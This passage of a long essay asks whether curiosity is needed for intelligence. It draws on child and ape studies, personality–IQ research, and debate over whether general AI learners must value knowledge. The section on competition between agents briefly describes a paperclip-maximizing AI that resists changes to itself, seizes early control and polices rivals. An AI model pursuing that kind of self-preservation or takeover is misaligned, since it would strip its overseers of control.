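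If asking for explanations were an innate habit, we would expect "why" questions to be common everywhere. Perhaps adults in some communities welcome them, while adults in others discourage them or expect children to learn by watching. That would fit Carruthers's suggestion that children discover that questions bring rewarding answers, since a child who gets few explanations has less reason to ask for them. But the children's other questions show that they wanted information, and they may have looked for causes in ways that would not appear in a record of their speech. Even in the tests with sham blocks and a disabled mechanism, few children asked why something had failed, although more investigated it.

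Adults can influence curiosity in other ways. In a study of Dutch infants that de Boer and colleagues cite, babies whose pointing brought a spoken reply from a caregiver tended to have larger vocabularies later, and those whose pointing brought no reply tended to have smaller ones. This makes sense if pointing is an early way to ask questions, though it doesn't show that the replies caused the difference. Teaching can narrow a child's exploration. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that when a helpful teacher shows a child one thing a toy does, the child reasonably infers that there isn't much else to find. The child learns that one thing quickly but considers fewer possibilities.

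Children's curiosity most plausibly combines an innate drive with learned habits. Infants seek out information before they can talk, and monkeys share some of infants' preferences, so adults can't have created the drive by rewarding questions. But adults probably strongly influence whether a child expresses it by asking "why".

### Children, apes and opaque cups

Since macaques share some of these preferences, human children may differ from other primates mainly in how much they will give up to explore. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2023), in *Comparative curiosity*, compared children with apes at a research centre in Leipzig. Each subject chose between a reward under a transparent cup and whatever was under an opaque cup, which always hid more. Apes received grapes and children received stickers. Subjects who chose the transparent cup didn't get to see what was under the opaque one.

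After these first choices, the subjects had two trials with a different kind of opaque cup and saw that it held more than the transparent one. They then chose between the original cups again. The table shows the results for one ape experiment and two experiments with children. In the first experiment with children, the experimenter told them that the game was to find stickers, and in the second only that it was about stickers.

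| | Chose the opaque cup at least once before the hint | Opaque choices before | Opaque choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | 5 of 21 | 16% | 68% |
| Children told to find stickers | 61 of 72 | 52% | 77% |
| Children not told | 40 of 52 | 41% | 56% |

The difference before the hint is larger than it looks, because the apes had 16 chances to try the opaque cup and the children had four. Of the five apes that tried it, three mostly chose according to which side a cup was on, and the other two had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment, so there is little sign that any of them tried it out of curiosity.

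Most of the apes changed their minds once they had seen that another opaque cup held more food. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think the apes reasoned by analogy from one cup to the other. Apes are usually slow to learn arbitrary rules, and in another of these experiments only 8 of 29 learned within six sessions which of two colours marked the cup with food. Those eight then found either a better reward or nothing under a cup of a new colour, and the ones that found a better reward were more willing to try yet another colour. In each case, the apes explored when they had reason to expect more food.

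The children's motive is less clear. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano count any exploration that reduces uncertainty as curiosity, whatever the reason, but a child who picks the opaque cup may simply be gambling on more stickers. Children told to find stickers chose it more often, as we would expect if they were gambling. But after the children in the other group had found the better reward, they went back to the transparent cup in 47 per cent of the following trials, so they evidently weren't just trying to collect as many stickers as possible. They may have wanted variety or been playing a game of their own.

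The apes may also have been more averse to risk than the children. A grape may matter more to an ape than a sticker does to a child, so the apes would have had more to lose by gambling. In Feehly, *Do Humans Have a More Curious Nature Than Our Ape Relatives?*, Sánchez-Amaro points out that there was no real risk, since the opaque cup was always better. But the subjects couldn't know that before they had tried it.

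Age is a bigger problem for the comparison. The children were three to five years old, while the chimpanzees in the main experiment averaged 26 years and the orangutans 25. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* notes that young great apes are more curious about objects than older ones. So the difference between the children and the apes may reflect age as much as species. Testing young apes and human adults with the same cups would help separate the two.

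### A childhood for exploring

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that humans have such a long childhood because it gives them time to explore before they have to exploit what they know. Children can risk more failed experiments than an animal that must feed itself, because adults feed and protect them and they have decades to use what they learn.

In the patch example, a parent that removed the danger could turn a risky trial from a loss into a large gain. The parent might also replace the food the young forager loses on the first day. The family's total would stay the same, but the young forager would always have enough to eat.

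Gopnik compares development to a computer search that starts "hot", trying very different solutions almost at random, and then "cools" until it makes only small improvements. A search that cools too early may settle on a poor solution before finding a better one. If children's minds work this way, children should try unlikely options more often than adults do, even when they earn fewer rewards as a result, and their choices should become less random as they grow up.

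In some experiments, people choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano describe one by Schulz and colleagues in which children aged 7 to 11 explored more than adults and earned less. The children's choices were no more random than the adults', but the children relied more on directed exploration, which means choosing options because they are uncertain. They were also worse at generalising from one option to similar ones. Altmann et al. describe another study in which children between four and nine also favoured uncertain options, and random exploration declined with age. Perhaps the randomness mostly disappears in early childhood, while the extra interest in uncertain options lasts longer. But even very young children don't try everything. Altmann et al. also cite a study in which 21-month-olds kept returning to a few favourite toys and rarely touched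 the rest.

Exploration could decline with age even if the drive to explore stayed constant, because children know less than adults and so have more to learn from almost anything. An adult who had examined a thousand latches would ignore the next one because there would be little left to learn from it. Experiments with equally unfamiliar options reduce this difference in knowledge but don't remove it, because adults still know more about how such tasks generally work. The children's difficulty with generalising might therefore explain some of their extra exploration.

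Gopnik's proposal also predicts that protection, as well as youth, encourages exploration. Evidence from orangutans supports this, since those in zoos, fed and protected all their lives, keep exploring long after wild ones have almost stopped. Evidence from other species fits less well. The ʻalalā becomes less afraid of new things as it ages, and octopuses explore without any parental care.

It is harder to show that humans evolved a long childhood because it let them explore. Large brains take years to grow, and children might explore during those years even if selection had lengthened childhood for some other reason. Comparing many species could test whether those with a longer protected youth have more varied skills as adults, after allowing for brain size and lifespan. If they do, exploration would be a more convincing explanation, though the animals might also learn those skills by watching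 their parents.

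## Are more curious people more intelligent?

If exploring teaches children useful things, the most curious people should know more than others, and perhaps reason better. This is easier to test in people than in goats or great tits, because thousands of people can fill in a questionnaire and take an intelligence test.

### Measuring curiosity and intelligence

Trait curiosity is how curious a person usually is, compared with other people. Psychologists mostly measure it by asking people how well statements describe them, or by asking a parent if the child is young. One scale, in *Uncertain world*, has ten statements that parents rate from "almost never" to "almost always". Some are about interest, such as "My child has fun learning about new topics or subjects". Others are about being bothered by not understanding something, which is closer to what Berlyne meant by curiosity.

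Researchers also use three overlapping measures. Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking. Typical intellectual engagement is how much people normally read, think and take an interest in ideas, rather than how well they can think when they try their hardest. Openness to experience is one of the five broad traits in the most widely used model of personality, and covers imagination and a love of art as well as curiosity. None of these is quite the same as wanting information for its own sake. For example, someone who loves chess problems may have a high need for cognition because they enjoy the effort, rather than because they want to know the answers.

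Intelligence tests cover many abilities, and the overlap between them is called the general factor, or *g*. Researchers also look for *g* in animals. *Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) reports an average correlation of about 0.30 between different abilities in people. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 15 points. Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the reasoning ability people use on unfamiliar problems such as finding the rule behind a pattern, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary.

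Some definitions make a link between curiosity and intelligence almost inevitable. According to *The neuromodulator of exploration*, some researchers count intelligence as part of openness, along with confidence in one's own intellect. If a questionnaire asks people whether they are good with ideas, their answers should correlate with their intelligence test scores even if curiosity is unrelated to intelligence.

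### A weak link, mostly with an interest in ideas

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combined the results of a very large number of studies. The table shows how several traits correlated with general mental ability.

| Trait | Correlation | Shared variance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.31 | 9.6% | 27,990 |
| Need for cognition | 0.25 | 6.3% | 9,476 |
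| Openness | 0.21 | 4.4% | 280,446 |
| Curiosity | 0.14 | 2.0% | 9,400 |
| Sensation seeking | 0.05 | 0.3% | 24,581 |
| Variety seeking | 0.03 | 0.1% | 26,897 |

A correlation of 0.2 means that differences in curiosity account for 4 per cent of the variance in intelligence, because shared variance is the square of the correlation. A person one standard deviation more curious than average has an expected IQ of 103. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone from the more curious half of the population has a 56 per cent chance of being in the more intelligent half.

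These figures are slightly too low because questionnaires and tests are imprecise. When Stanek and Ones corrected for this, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.17 for curiosity and from 0.31 to 0.40 for interest in ideas. The link also varies between studies. Stanek and Ones estimated that the corrected correlation for curiosity lies between 0.01 and 0.33 in about 80 per cent of settings.

Jeromy Anglim and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.2 between openness and intelligence in another large synthesis, according to the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams. The website Clearer Thinking reports that, within openness, interest in ideas again had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.25. In Clearer Thinking's own data, a broad measure of openness had almost no correlation with intelligence (0.01).

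A taste for variety, the closest of these traits to neophilia, is almost unrelated to intelligence. Similarly, animals' boldness towards new objects had no reliable link with how well they learned. More intelligent people tend to like ideas, but they are hardly more likely than others to want new experiences of every kind.

### Is the link with reasoning or with knowledge?

One possible explanation for the link comes from investment theories, which propose that people acquire knowledge by investing their reasoning ability in learning, and that personality affects how much they invest. *What Is Mathematical Giftedness?* describes a version in which open people seek out intellectually challenging activities and therefore learn more. Two people who reason equally well at 15 could then know very different amounts at 40. If this is the main reason for the link, curiosity should correlate more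 strongly with knowledge than with reasoning ability.

Several results fit this prediction. Anglim and colleagues found that openness was more closely linked to knowledge than to reasoning. *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability* reports that personality explained about three times as much of the variation in German adults' knowledge as in their reasoning, mainly because of openness.

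The pattern in Stanek and Ones's figures is less clear. The table gives correlations, with the number of people in brackets. Inductive reasoning means working out a rule from examples, and sequential reasoning means drawing conclusions step by step from given rules.

| Ability | Openness | Interest in ideas | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, general measures | 0.07 (102,353) | 0.17 (44,000) | 0.11 (1,171) |
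| Inductive reasoning | 0.16 (374,131) | 0.13 (41,165) | 0.17 (73,707) |
| Sequential reasoning | 0.24 (57,485) | 0.06 (8,660) | no data |
| Acquired knowledge | 0.19 (2,652) | 0.30 (1,220) | 0.09 (178) |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.07 (76,510) | no data | 0.16 (71,946) |

As predicted, interest in ideas is more strongly linked to acquired knowledge than to reasoning, but openness is more strongly linked to sequential reasoning. Curiosity correlates about equally with inductive reasoning and mathematical knowledge, and these are the only two correlations for curiosity that come from large samples. So curiosity may well be more closely tied to knowledge than to reasoning, but the difference depends on which scales and tests researchers use.

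### Curious students and school results

School performance is a more practical measure of what people learn. In *The hungry mind*, the psychologist Sophie von Stumm and two co-authors combined about 200 earlier studies, covering some 50,000 students according to Founding Fuel's *FF Daily #533*. They measured curiosity as typical intellectual engagement and calculated how well it predicted performance among students of equal intelligence and conscientiousness.

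An invented example shows how this works. Suppose curiosity correlates 0.3 with grades, intelligence correlates 0.5 with grades, and the two traits correlate 0.2 with each other. Curious students then owe some of their good grades to being slightly more intelligent. Among equally intelligent students, an extra standard deviation of curiosity predicts grades that are higher by

(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations.

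In the real data, intelligence was the best predictor of performance. Curiosity mattered about as much as conscientiousness, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Intellectual Curiosity Predicts Academic Success, Study Finds*, and the two together mattered about as much as intelligence. This fits investment theories well because it suggests that curious students learn more than their intelligence alone would predict. But students who get good grades may also come to enjoy intellectual work.

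In *Faces and phases of epistemic curiosity in science learning*, parents rated their children's curiosity when the children started school, and the ratings modestly predicted how much science the children learned later. Intelligence added little to the prediction once the researchers had allowed for curiosity and earlier knowledge. Intelligence may still have mattered, since more intelligent children had probably acquired more of that earlier knowledge. Parents may also describe a child who already knows a lot as curious.

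### Which comes first?

The longest of these follow-up studies began in Mauritius in the early 1970s. *Stimulation Seeking and Intelligence* (Raine, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002) used data on 1,795 three-year-olds. Research assistants rated how readily each child left its mother to explore new toys, how much it talked to the assistant, how friendly it was and how it played with other children. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for stimulation seeking and tested the children's IQ at age 11.

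The correlation between stimulation seeking and IQ at age 11 was 0.25. Children in the top 15 per cent for stimulation seeking had an average IQ of 104.5 at that age, compared with 92.7 for those in roughly the bottom 15 per cent. Parents' education and jobs explained little of the link. Of the four ratings, exploring toys had the highest correlation with later IQ (0.24), but it was not clearly higher than the other three.

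Raine and colleagues suggest that children who explore and talk to people create a stimulating environment for themselves, which then improves their abilities. But stimulation seekers already did better on mental tests at age three, with a correlation of 0.36, and scores at three correlated 0.30 with IQ at 11. From these figures, one can estimate the link between stimulation seeking and later IQ among children who had equal scores at age three:

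(0.25 − 0.36 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.36²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.16.

The early tests were not very reliable, so controlling for children's actual ability at age three would probably weaken the link further. Shyness may also have lowered both scores, because assistants rated friendliness and talkativeness during the mental tests. A child too frightened to speak would have seemed less able and less interested in stimulation.

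De Boer and colleagues measured curiosity more narrowly, as how strongly 8-month-olds' looking times depended on how much there was to learn. They gave 60 of these children an IQ test at three and a half. They originally planned to look for a straight-line relationship, and they found none (p = 0.27). A more flexible curve, which they chose before analysing the data, explained 22 per cent of the variation in IQ, while a simpler curve explained 10 per cent. The link appeared only in the most curious third of the infants.

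De Boer and colleagues suggest that high curiosity helps children, while low curiosity isn't necessarily a disadvantage. Each third had only 20 children, so this is a hypothesis for a larger study to test. Few of the children had below-average scores, and 93 per cent of the families had at least one caregiver with a higher education, so the study could easily have missed a disadvantage among less curious children.

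Able people may also become more curious because they find thinking more rewarding. As *Becoming a "Hungry Mind"* explains, a child who usually solves puzzles is likely to enjoy them, gain confidence and look for more, while a child who usually fails has less reason to try.

Both processes could operate at once. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) reports a study that tested 341 German students in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Students with a higher need for cognition tended to improve more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better tended to gain more need for cognition. *Mind-Personality Relations from Childhood to Early Adulthood* cites another study in which openness predicted how reasoning developed from adolescence to early adulthood.

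However, neither need for cognition nor reasoning predicted how much the German students' knowledge grew, although an effect on growth is what investment theories most clearly predict. A year may be too short to detect one, particularly when every student takes much the same lessons. Curiosity might make more difference once people can choose what to read and do.

A third factor could also raise both curiosity and intelligence. Raine and colleagues think genes are as plausible an explanation as a stimulating environment. They cite a study of 1,591 pairs of twins in which genes accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the variation in stimulation seeking.

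More recent genetic research makes it less likely that the same genes make people both curious and good at reasoning, which is one version of this explanation. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* found that openness had strong genetic associations with knowledge but minimal ones with reasoning. This fits investment theories better, because genes that make people open could lead them to learn more, but it doesn't rule out genes that affect openness and knowledge separately.

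### What questionnaires and samples can hide

Nearly all the correlations for adults rely on self-reports. People who think they are clever may say they enjoy thinking because it suits their self-image, which would exaggerate the link with intelligence. Other errors would hide the link. For example, a physics student who compares herself with her classmates may rate her own curiosity lower than someone who reads one popular science book a year rates theirs. *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization* analysed 90,215 people's answers to a need-for-cognition scale. Negatively worded statements distorted the results, probably because some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content.

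Scores on curiosity scales are somewhat related to what people do. In *The Development of Intellect in Emerging Adults*, young adults with higher scores did more activities involving learning, with average correlations of 0.43 for leisure and 0.26 for work. But the scales predict less well how people look for information in experiments. *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure* tested 820 people with 15 personality questionnaires and nine tasks. Need for cognition, thrill seeking and tolerance of stress predicted how people sought information better than openness and two central kinds of curiosity did.

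The correlation also depends on who is studied. If it is 0.20 in the whole population, it will be only about 0.12 among people of above-average intelligence, because their intelligence scores vary less. Studies of university students may therefore underestimate the link.

### Why differences between people can't show that curiosity is necessary

Even a perfect measurement of the correlation between curiosity and intelligence would not show whether intelligence requires curiosity. Every runner needs a heart, but having one doesn't correlate with speed, because all runners have one. Similarly, if intelligence requires only a little curiosity and everyone has enough, the correlation could be zero. So the weak correlations in these studies are not evidence against the claim that intelligence requires curiosity.

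Even a strong correlation between curiosity and intelligence wouldn't show that intelligence requires an epistemic drive. Tennis players who have had more coaching tend to play better, but some people learn to play without a coach. A correlation shows how intelligence tends to vary with curiosity within the human range, whereas the claim is about a mind with no epistemic drive at all.

Researchers can't use this trend to estimate the intelligence of someone with no curiosity, because no questionnaire shows how far below average zero curiosity is. At 3 IQ points per standard deviation of curiosity, the estimate would be an IQ of 85 if zero is five standard deviations below average, and 40 if it is 20 below. There is also no reason to expect the trend to stay the same outside the range that researchers have measured. Intelligence might collapse without curiosity, or it might level off well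 before curiosity reaches zero.

A highly intelligent person with no curiosity would disprove the claim that intelligence requires curiosity, but a very low curiosity score doesn't show that a person has none. Someone who is bored by ideas may still want to know who is at the door or what the neighbours are arguing about. Low-scoring adults may also have been curious as infants and learned a great deal then, much as wild orangutans explore mostly when they are young.

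If investment theories are right, curiosity helps people partly by making them spend more time learning. Fear of failing an exam or the prospect of a better job can also make people spend more time learning. But students who study for those reasons have some curiosity too, so their success doesn't show how well a person could learn without any.

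## Does a general learner need to want knowledge for its own sake?

Studies of people can't settle whether general learning needs an epistemic drive. The last two steps of the argument from animals assume that it does, first in intelligent animals and then in every other general learner. People who defend these steps may have any of four claims in mind:

| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
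|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No possible mind could be a general learner without an epistemic drive | A coherent design for such a mind, even one that nobody could build |
| Practical need | A learner with limited time, memory and foresight can't become general without the drive | One real general learner that never had the drive |
| Tendency | Evolution or training usually gives general learners the drive | Many general learners that lack it |
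| Fact about animals | The most intelligent animals have the drive | An intelligent species that lacks it |

Animal studies give direct evidence only about animals. The conclusion that every general learner will value knowledge requires at least the practical claim, since a mere tendency to value knowledge would make that conclusion likely at best. The weak form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what minds are possible, so only the claim that a general learner must value knowledge would, if true, refute it.

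### A mind that works out what to learn

The claim that a general learner needs to want knowledge for its own sake is the easiest of these claims to doubt. The forager that wanted only figs could calculate that looking around from the lookout was worth two figs, and a more capable agent could calculate the value of almost anything it might learn in the same way.

An agent that values knowledge only as a means to other goals could still have good reasons to study things with no immediate use. Suppose a fact takes 20 units of effort to learn, has a 1 per cent chance of mattering in any one decision, and is worth 50 units when it does. Learning it would be a waste for an agent with one decision ahead, because the expected benefit is half a unit, but worthwhile for an agent with 100 such decisions ahead, because the expected benefit is 50 units. An agent that expects a long future full of unfamiliar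 problems might therefore study physics, mathematics and other minds, and appear very curious. Unlike an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake, it would stop as soon as the information was no longer worth the effort.

An intelligent mind may have to want to think, since thinking takes effort, but it could want to think only as a way to get something else, such as figs. A more serious objection to the idea that a learner could value knowledge only for its uses is that it must already know a lot to estimate what a fact is worth. This is a problem for learners that start out knowing little, so it matters to whether general learners need curiosity in practice. But a possible mind could start with the knowledge it needs. The description of such a mind contains no contradiction, so wanting knowledge for its own sake is probably not strictly necessary for a general learner.

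### Behaving curiously without valuing curiosity

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares begins with survival. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot with no survival instinct or fear of death could work this out and reject any plan that involved walking in front of a truck.

Soares thinks that to achieve difficult goals, an AI probably has to notice what surprises or confuses it, and keep paying attention until it has an explanation. People call this behaviour curiosity, but they also use the word for the evolved drive that causes the behaviour in humans, and for something they enjoy and care about for its own sake. Soares argues that a system can need the behaviour without valuing curiosity for its own sake. He suspects that AI systems will not value curiosity as people do, though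 he doesn't rule out that they will have something like the human drive.

In people too, the behaviour, the drive and the value don't always occur together. A traveller who reads a timetable only to catch a train has the behaviour without the drive. Someone who can't stop checking the news, and wishes they could, has a drive they don't value. Someone who is bored by history but thinks it would be good to find it interesting has the value without the drive.

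Soares's distinction is enough to show that useful behaviour doesn't imply a final goal. It doesn't show that a real learner with limited abilities could behave curiously enough without the drive. Showing that would require a plausible account of how else the learner might explore.

### Limits that a built learner may not have

The commenter who listed the conditions for curiosity thinks animals need it because of a particular combination of limits, many of which artificial learners can avoid.

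One limit is how little an animal can inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, enough to store roughly 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. So a kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent cat. The commenter's robot cat starts with its predecessors' skills, so it might need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its new body.

Robots could also pool their experience directly, whereas people can share only what they can put into words or demonstrate. The commenter describes how a group of robots could explore even though no single robot is curious. Suppose their shared model gives a 70 per cent chance that the best route is over a bridge and a 30 per cent chance that it is through a tunnel. Each of 100 robots picks one of these beliefs at random, with those probabilities, and acts as if it were certain of it. The commenter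 compares the individual robots to "zealous closed-minded fanatics". About 70 robots take the bridge and 30 take the tunnel, and the shared model learns from all of them. If the chance that the tunnel is better falls to 1 per cent, only about one robot in 100 will still try it.

Other substitutes are simpler. A program can occasionally pick an action at random, which the commenter says works surprisingly well. It can practise in a simulation, where mistakes do little harm. It can also learn from people's mistakes, which are recorded in enormous amounts of video.

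These methods work less well when success requires a long series of correct choices. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and a mistake sends it back to the start. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a million robots try once each, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the task takes 40 correct choices, the chance per attempt is about one in a trillion, and the million robots will almost certainly all fail.

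A single robot that liked reaching new places, and remembered the way, would need at most 41 attempts, because each mistake would rule out one wrong choice. A robot without that liking could do as well if it worked out that the reward probably lay further along. So pooled experience and random choices can replace curiosity on some problems, but on others a learner needs either curiosity or the ability to reason about where to look.

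### How a beginner could get started

A beginner may not be able to reason that well. Another reader of Soares's essay accepts that a superintelligent system could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks how the system would become superintelligent. The reader thinks a curiosity drive is a very effective way to get there, because it gives a learner extra rewards that help it improve through play. The reader therefore expects powerful AI systems to have such drives unless their builders make a considerable effort to leave them out.

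The best argument for the practical claim is that a learner often can't calculate what information is worth. To do that, it would have to know what decisions it will face, what it might find out and how the answer would change its choices. An infant knows almost none of this, but it can still follow a rule such as "keep looking where your predictions are improving". The simulated birds of Sorg and colleagues fit this argument, since a reward for novelty helped those that planned a few steps ahead but not those that planned far enough.

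Singh and colleagues' search over reward functions produced learners that found opening boxes rewarding. A similar search would probably also favour something like curiosity if the world is complex and the learner starts out weak. Evolution may have carried out such a search on a much larger scale. Engineers who write reward functions by hand might also add curiosity if they find it improves performance, so the drive could be common even without an evolutionary search.

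But the best reward function depends on where the learner starts. A search that begins every trial with a blank network should favour curiosity more than one that begins with a copy of an experienced network. Such a search also gives little evidence about what a mature learner needs. Once a learner can reason about what it needs to know, its builders might be able to remove its curiosity without making it less capable. Wild orangutans explore mostly when they are young, so a drive that matters early may matter less later. If general learners needed curiosity only at the beginning, the practical claim would be true, but a mature general learner might not value knowledge for its own sake.

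Learners can also pick up useful habits that nobody rewarded directly. The program AlphaZero learned chess from the results of games it played against itself. It never received a reward for keeping its queen, though losing the queen is usually disastrous. Its search does give extra attention to moves it has examined little, but it gets no reward for that either. A general learner might discover in the same way that gathering information tends to lead to success.

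The comparison with chess is weaker where success is rare. Every game of chess has a result, so even a poor player gets regular feedback. A beginner at the 40-choice task would never succeed, so it would have nothing to learn from. The practical claim is therefore most plausible for a learner that starts with little knowledge, plans badly and rarely gets rewarded. Young mammals fit that description better than a machine that starts with a large store of human knowledge.

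### Would competition favour a love of knowledge?

Even if learners don't need the drive, competition between them might favour those that have it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that a brilliant agent that cares only about making paperclips is unlikely to win a long competition against agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding more of the world. The essay accepts that such a paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality.

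The argument is that keeping a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. As the paperclip-maker's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal even after it realises that it wants them only because of an accident of its training. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that care about intelligence itself would not have these disadvantages.

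The essay grants that an agent can seek knowledge as a means to making paperclips, which is a bigger concession than it may seem. Suppose an agent that invests everything in its own abilities doubles its resources every year. A paperclip-maker with 20 years would do best to invest everything until the end, when it would have about a million times its original resources. It would grow as fast as an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake, so competition would favour neither.

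If the paperclip-maker lost 1 per cent of its resources each year by keeping its narrow goal, it would have about 82 per cent as much as its rival after 20 years and 37 per cent after 100. So the outcome depends on the size of the loss and how long the competition lasts. The essay gives no estimate of either. It also leaves out the resources that an agent with a love of knowledge will sometimes use to study things that never help it compete, much as starlings give up food for useless information. Strong competition might favour agents that seek exactly as much knowledge as they can use.

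The essay discusses the possibility that a system with a narrow goal could win early and then prevent further competition. It argues that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence, because the winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. That seems right, but the winner could value its intelligence purely as a means of staying in control.

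The essay also uses human history to suggest that goals broaden as intelligence grows. People whose ancestors had an urge to explore the next valley now map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Goals may broaden in this way, but people had a drive to explore from the start, so their history doesn't show that a learner that began by wanting paperclips would come to love knowledge.

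In the comments, one reader doubts that competition favours intelligence. The reader argues that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, even though evolution adapts them slowly. Simple artificial agents that could copy themselves easily, change quickly and adopt one another's useful tricks might outcompete very intelligent ones through numbers and variety. Another comment replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Both comments may be right, since an agent can be good at surviving and bad at gaining control. But if the competition is only for survival, the essay's argument needs another reason why intelligence would win.

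A third reader finds the essay's claim plausible but struggles to make it concrete enough to bet on. The essay lists results that would count against the claim, such as agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beating agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. But it reports no experiments that look for such results, so its version of the tendency claim is a conjecture for now.

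### What a few related species can show

The number of curious animals is not by itself good evidence for the tendency claim, because they are not independent cases. All mammals and birds descend from a common ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. If that ancestor already found new things rewarding, apes, rats, ravens and kea may all have inherited the drive from it, and they would count as one example of the drive evolving rather than four.

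High intelligence has probably evolved separately only a handful of times. Apes and the crow family are good candidates for separate origins, and octopuses may be another. Suppose there have been five origins, and all five produced curious animals. Even if 45 per cent of all such origins led to incurious species, all five would turn out curious about one time in 20. With 100 independent origins, the chance of all being curious would fall to about one in 20 if only 3 per cent of origins led to incurious species. Counting each species as an independent origin therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

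More origins would not solve the whole problem, because all animals share certain limits. They all have to find food, and when they die, most of what they have learned is lost. If curiosity is useful because of these limits, we would expect every intelligent animal to be curious even if intelligence alone didn't require it.

The commenter on Soares's essay makes a similar point about sleep and dreaming. Dreams may help an animal build a more reliable picture of the world or practise movements, and sleep may keep the connections in its brain from growing too strong. A robot could use computers to improve its picture of the world while it is awake. It could practise movements once, before anyone switched it on, and its designers could easily limit the strength of its connections. So even if all intelligent animals sleep, we should not conclude that intelligent machines must sleep too.

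Someone who claims that a general learner must want knowledge for its own sake can reply that curiosity is much more closely connected with learning than sleep is. This is a fair reply, but it relies on how learning works, not on how many animals are curious. The problem of how a beginner gets started therefore supports the claim better than a longer list of curious species would.

Curiosity researchers may also introduce bias, because they chose to spend their lives finding things out and they often measure intelligence with puzzle boxes, which favour animals that like to explore. Any species that wonders whether intelligence requires curiosity must itself be curious, so our own curiosity is weak evidence about intelligent species in general.

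Introspection can mislead us in the same way. A scientist who imagines losing all curiosity probably imagines learning very little. That suggests human minds depend on curiosity to learn, but a learner built differently might not need it.

### What current AI systems add

AI systems are a useful check because they don't share an animal's ancestry or body. The most relevant are language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and then receive further training. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well such models choose experiments. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent, the same one for all participants, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The study also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared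 the models with the best human attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this human baseline (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing time to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40 hours. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while one leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

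The models also seemed to gather information when they had a use for it. Jaffe and Sherburn made a variant of four of the problems that hid the scoring method and the data models could normally use to test their solutions. Both models they tried on this variant built their own tests in almost every run. A learner that wanted only a high score would have reason to do the same.

But a system can choose experiments well without choosing good questions, and here the researchers supplied the problems. An AI model labelled 540 of the solutions submitted by models and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The experts' solutions contained none either, so the result may reflect the problems more than the models. It is not a general limit of AI models, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

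Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come closer to testing the choice of questions. They asked models which was better in each of 92 pairs of research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. A model could do badly at this because it doesn't care what is worth knowing, but it could equally just be a poor judge.

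The same ambiguity affects tests on everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They may have stopped there because they lacked curiosity. But they also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they may have stopped because they thought they had already done well.

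Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that agents built from language models don't explore out of curiosity. In their view, a curious agent must do four things:

- predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions as it goes
- choose actions partly because they will improve its predictions
- keep what it has learned after the original observations have left its working memory

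To be curious in an open-ended way, the agent must also choose what to investigate. An agent studying a new material is only sampling if it generates many varied ideas, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent would keep several rival hypotheses, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them and use the result to choose the next experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues think most current agents resemble the agent that only samples, because their networks don't change while someone is using them.

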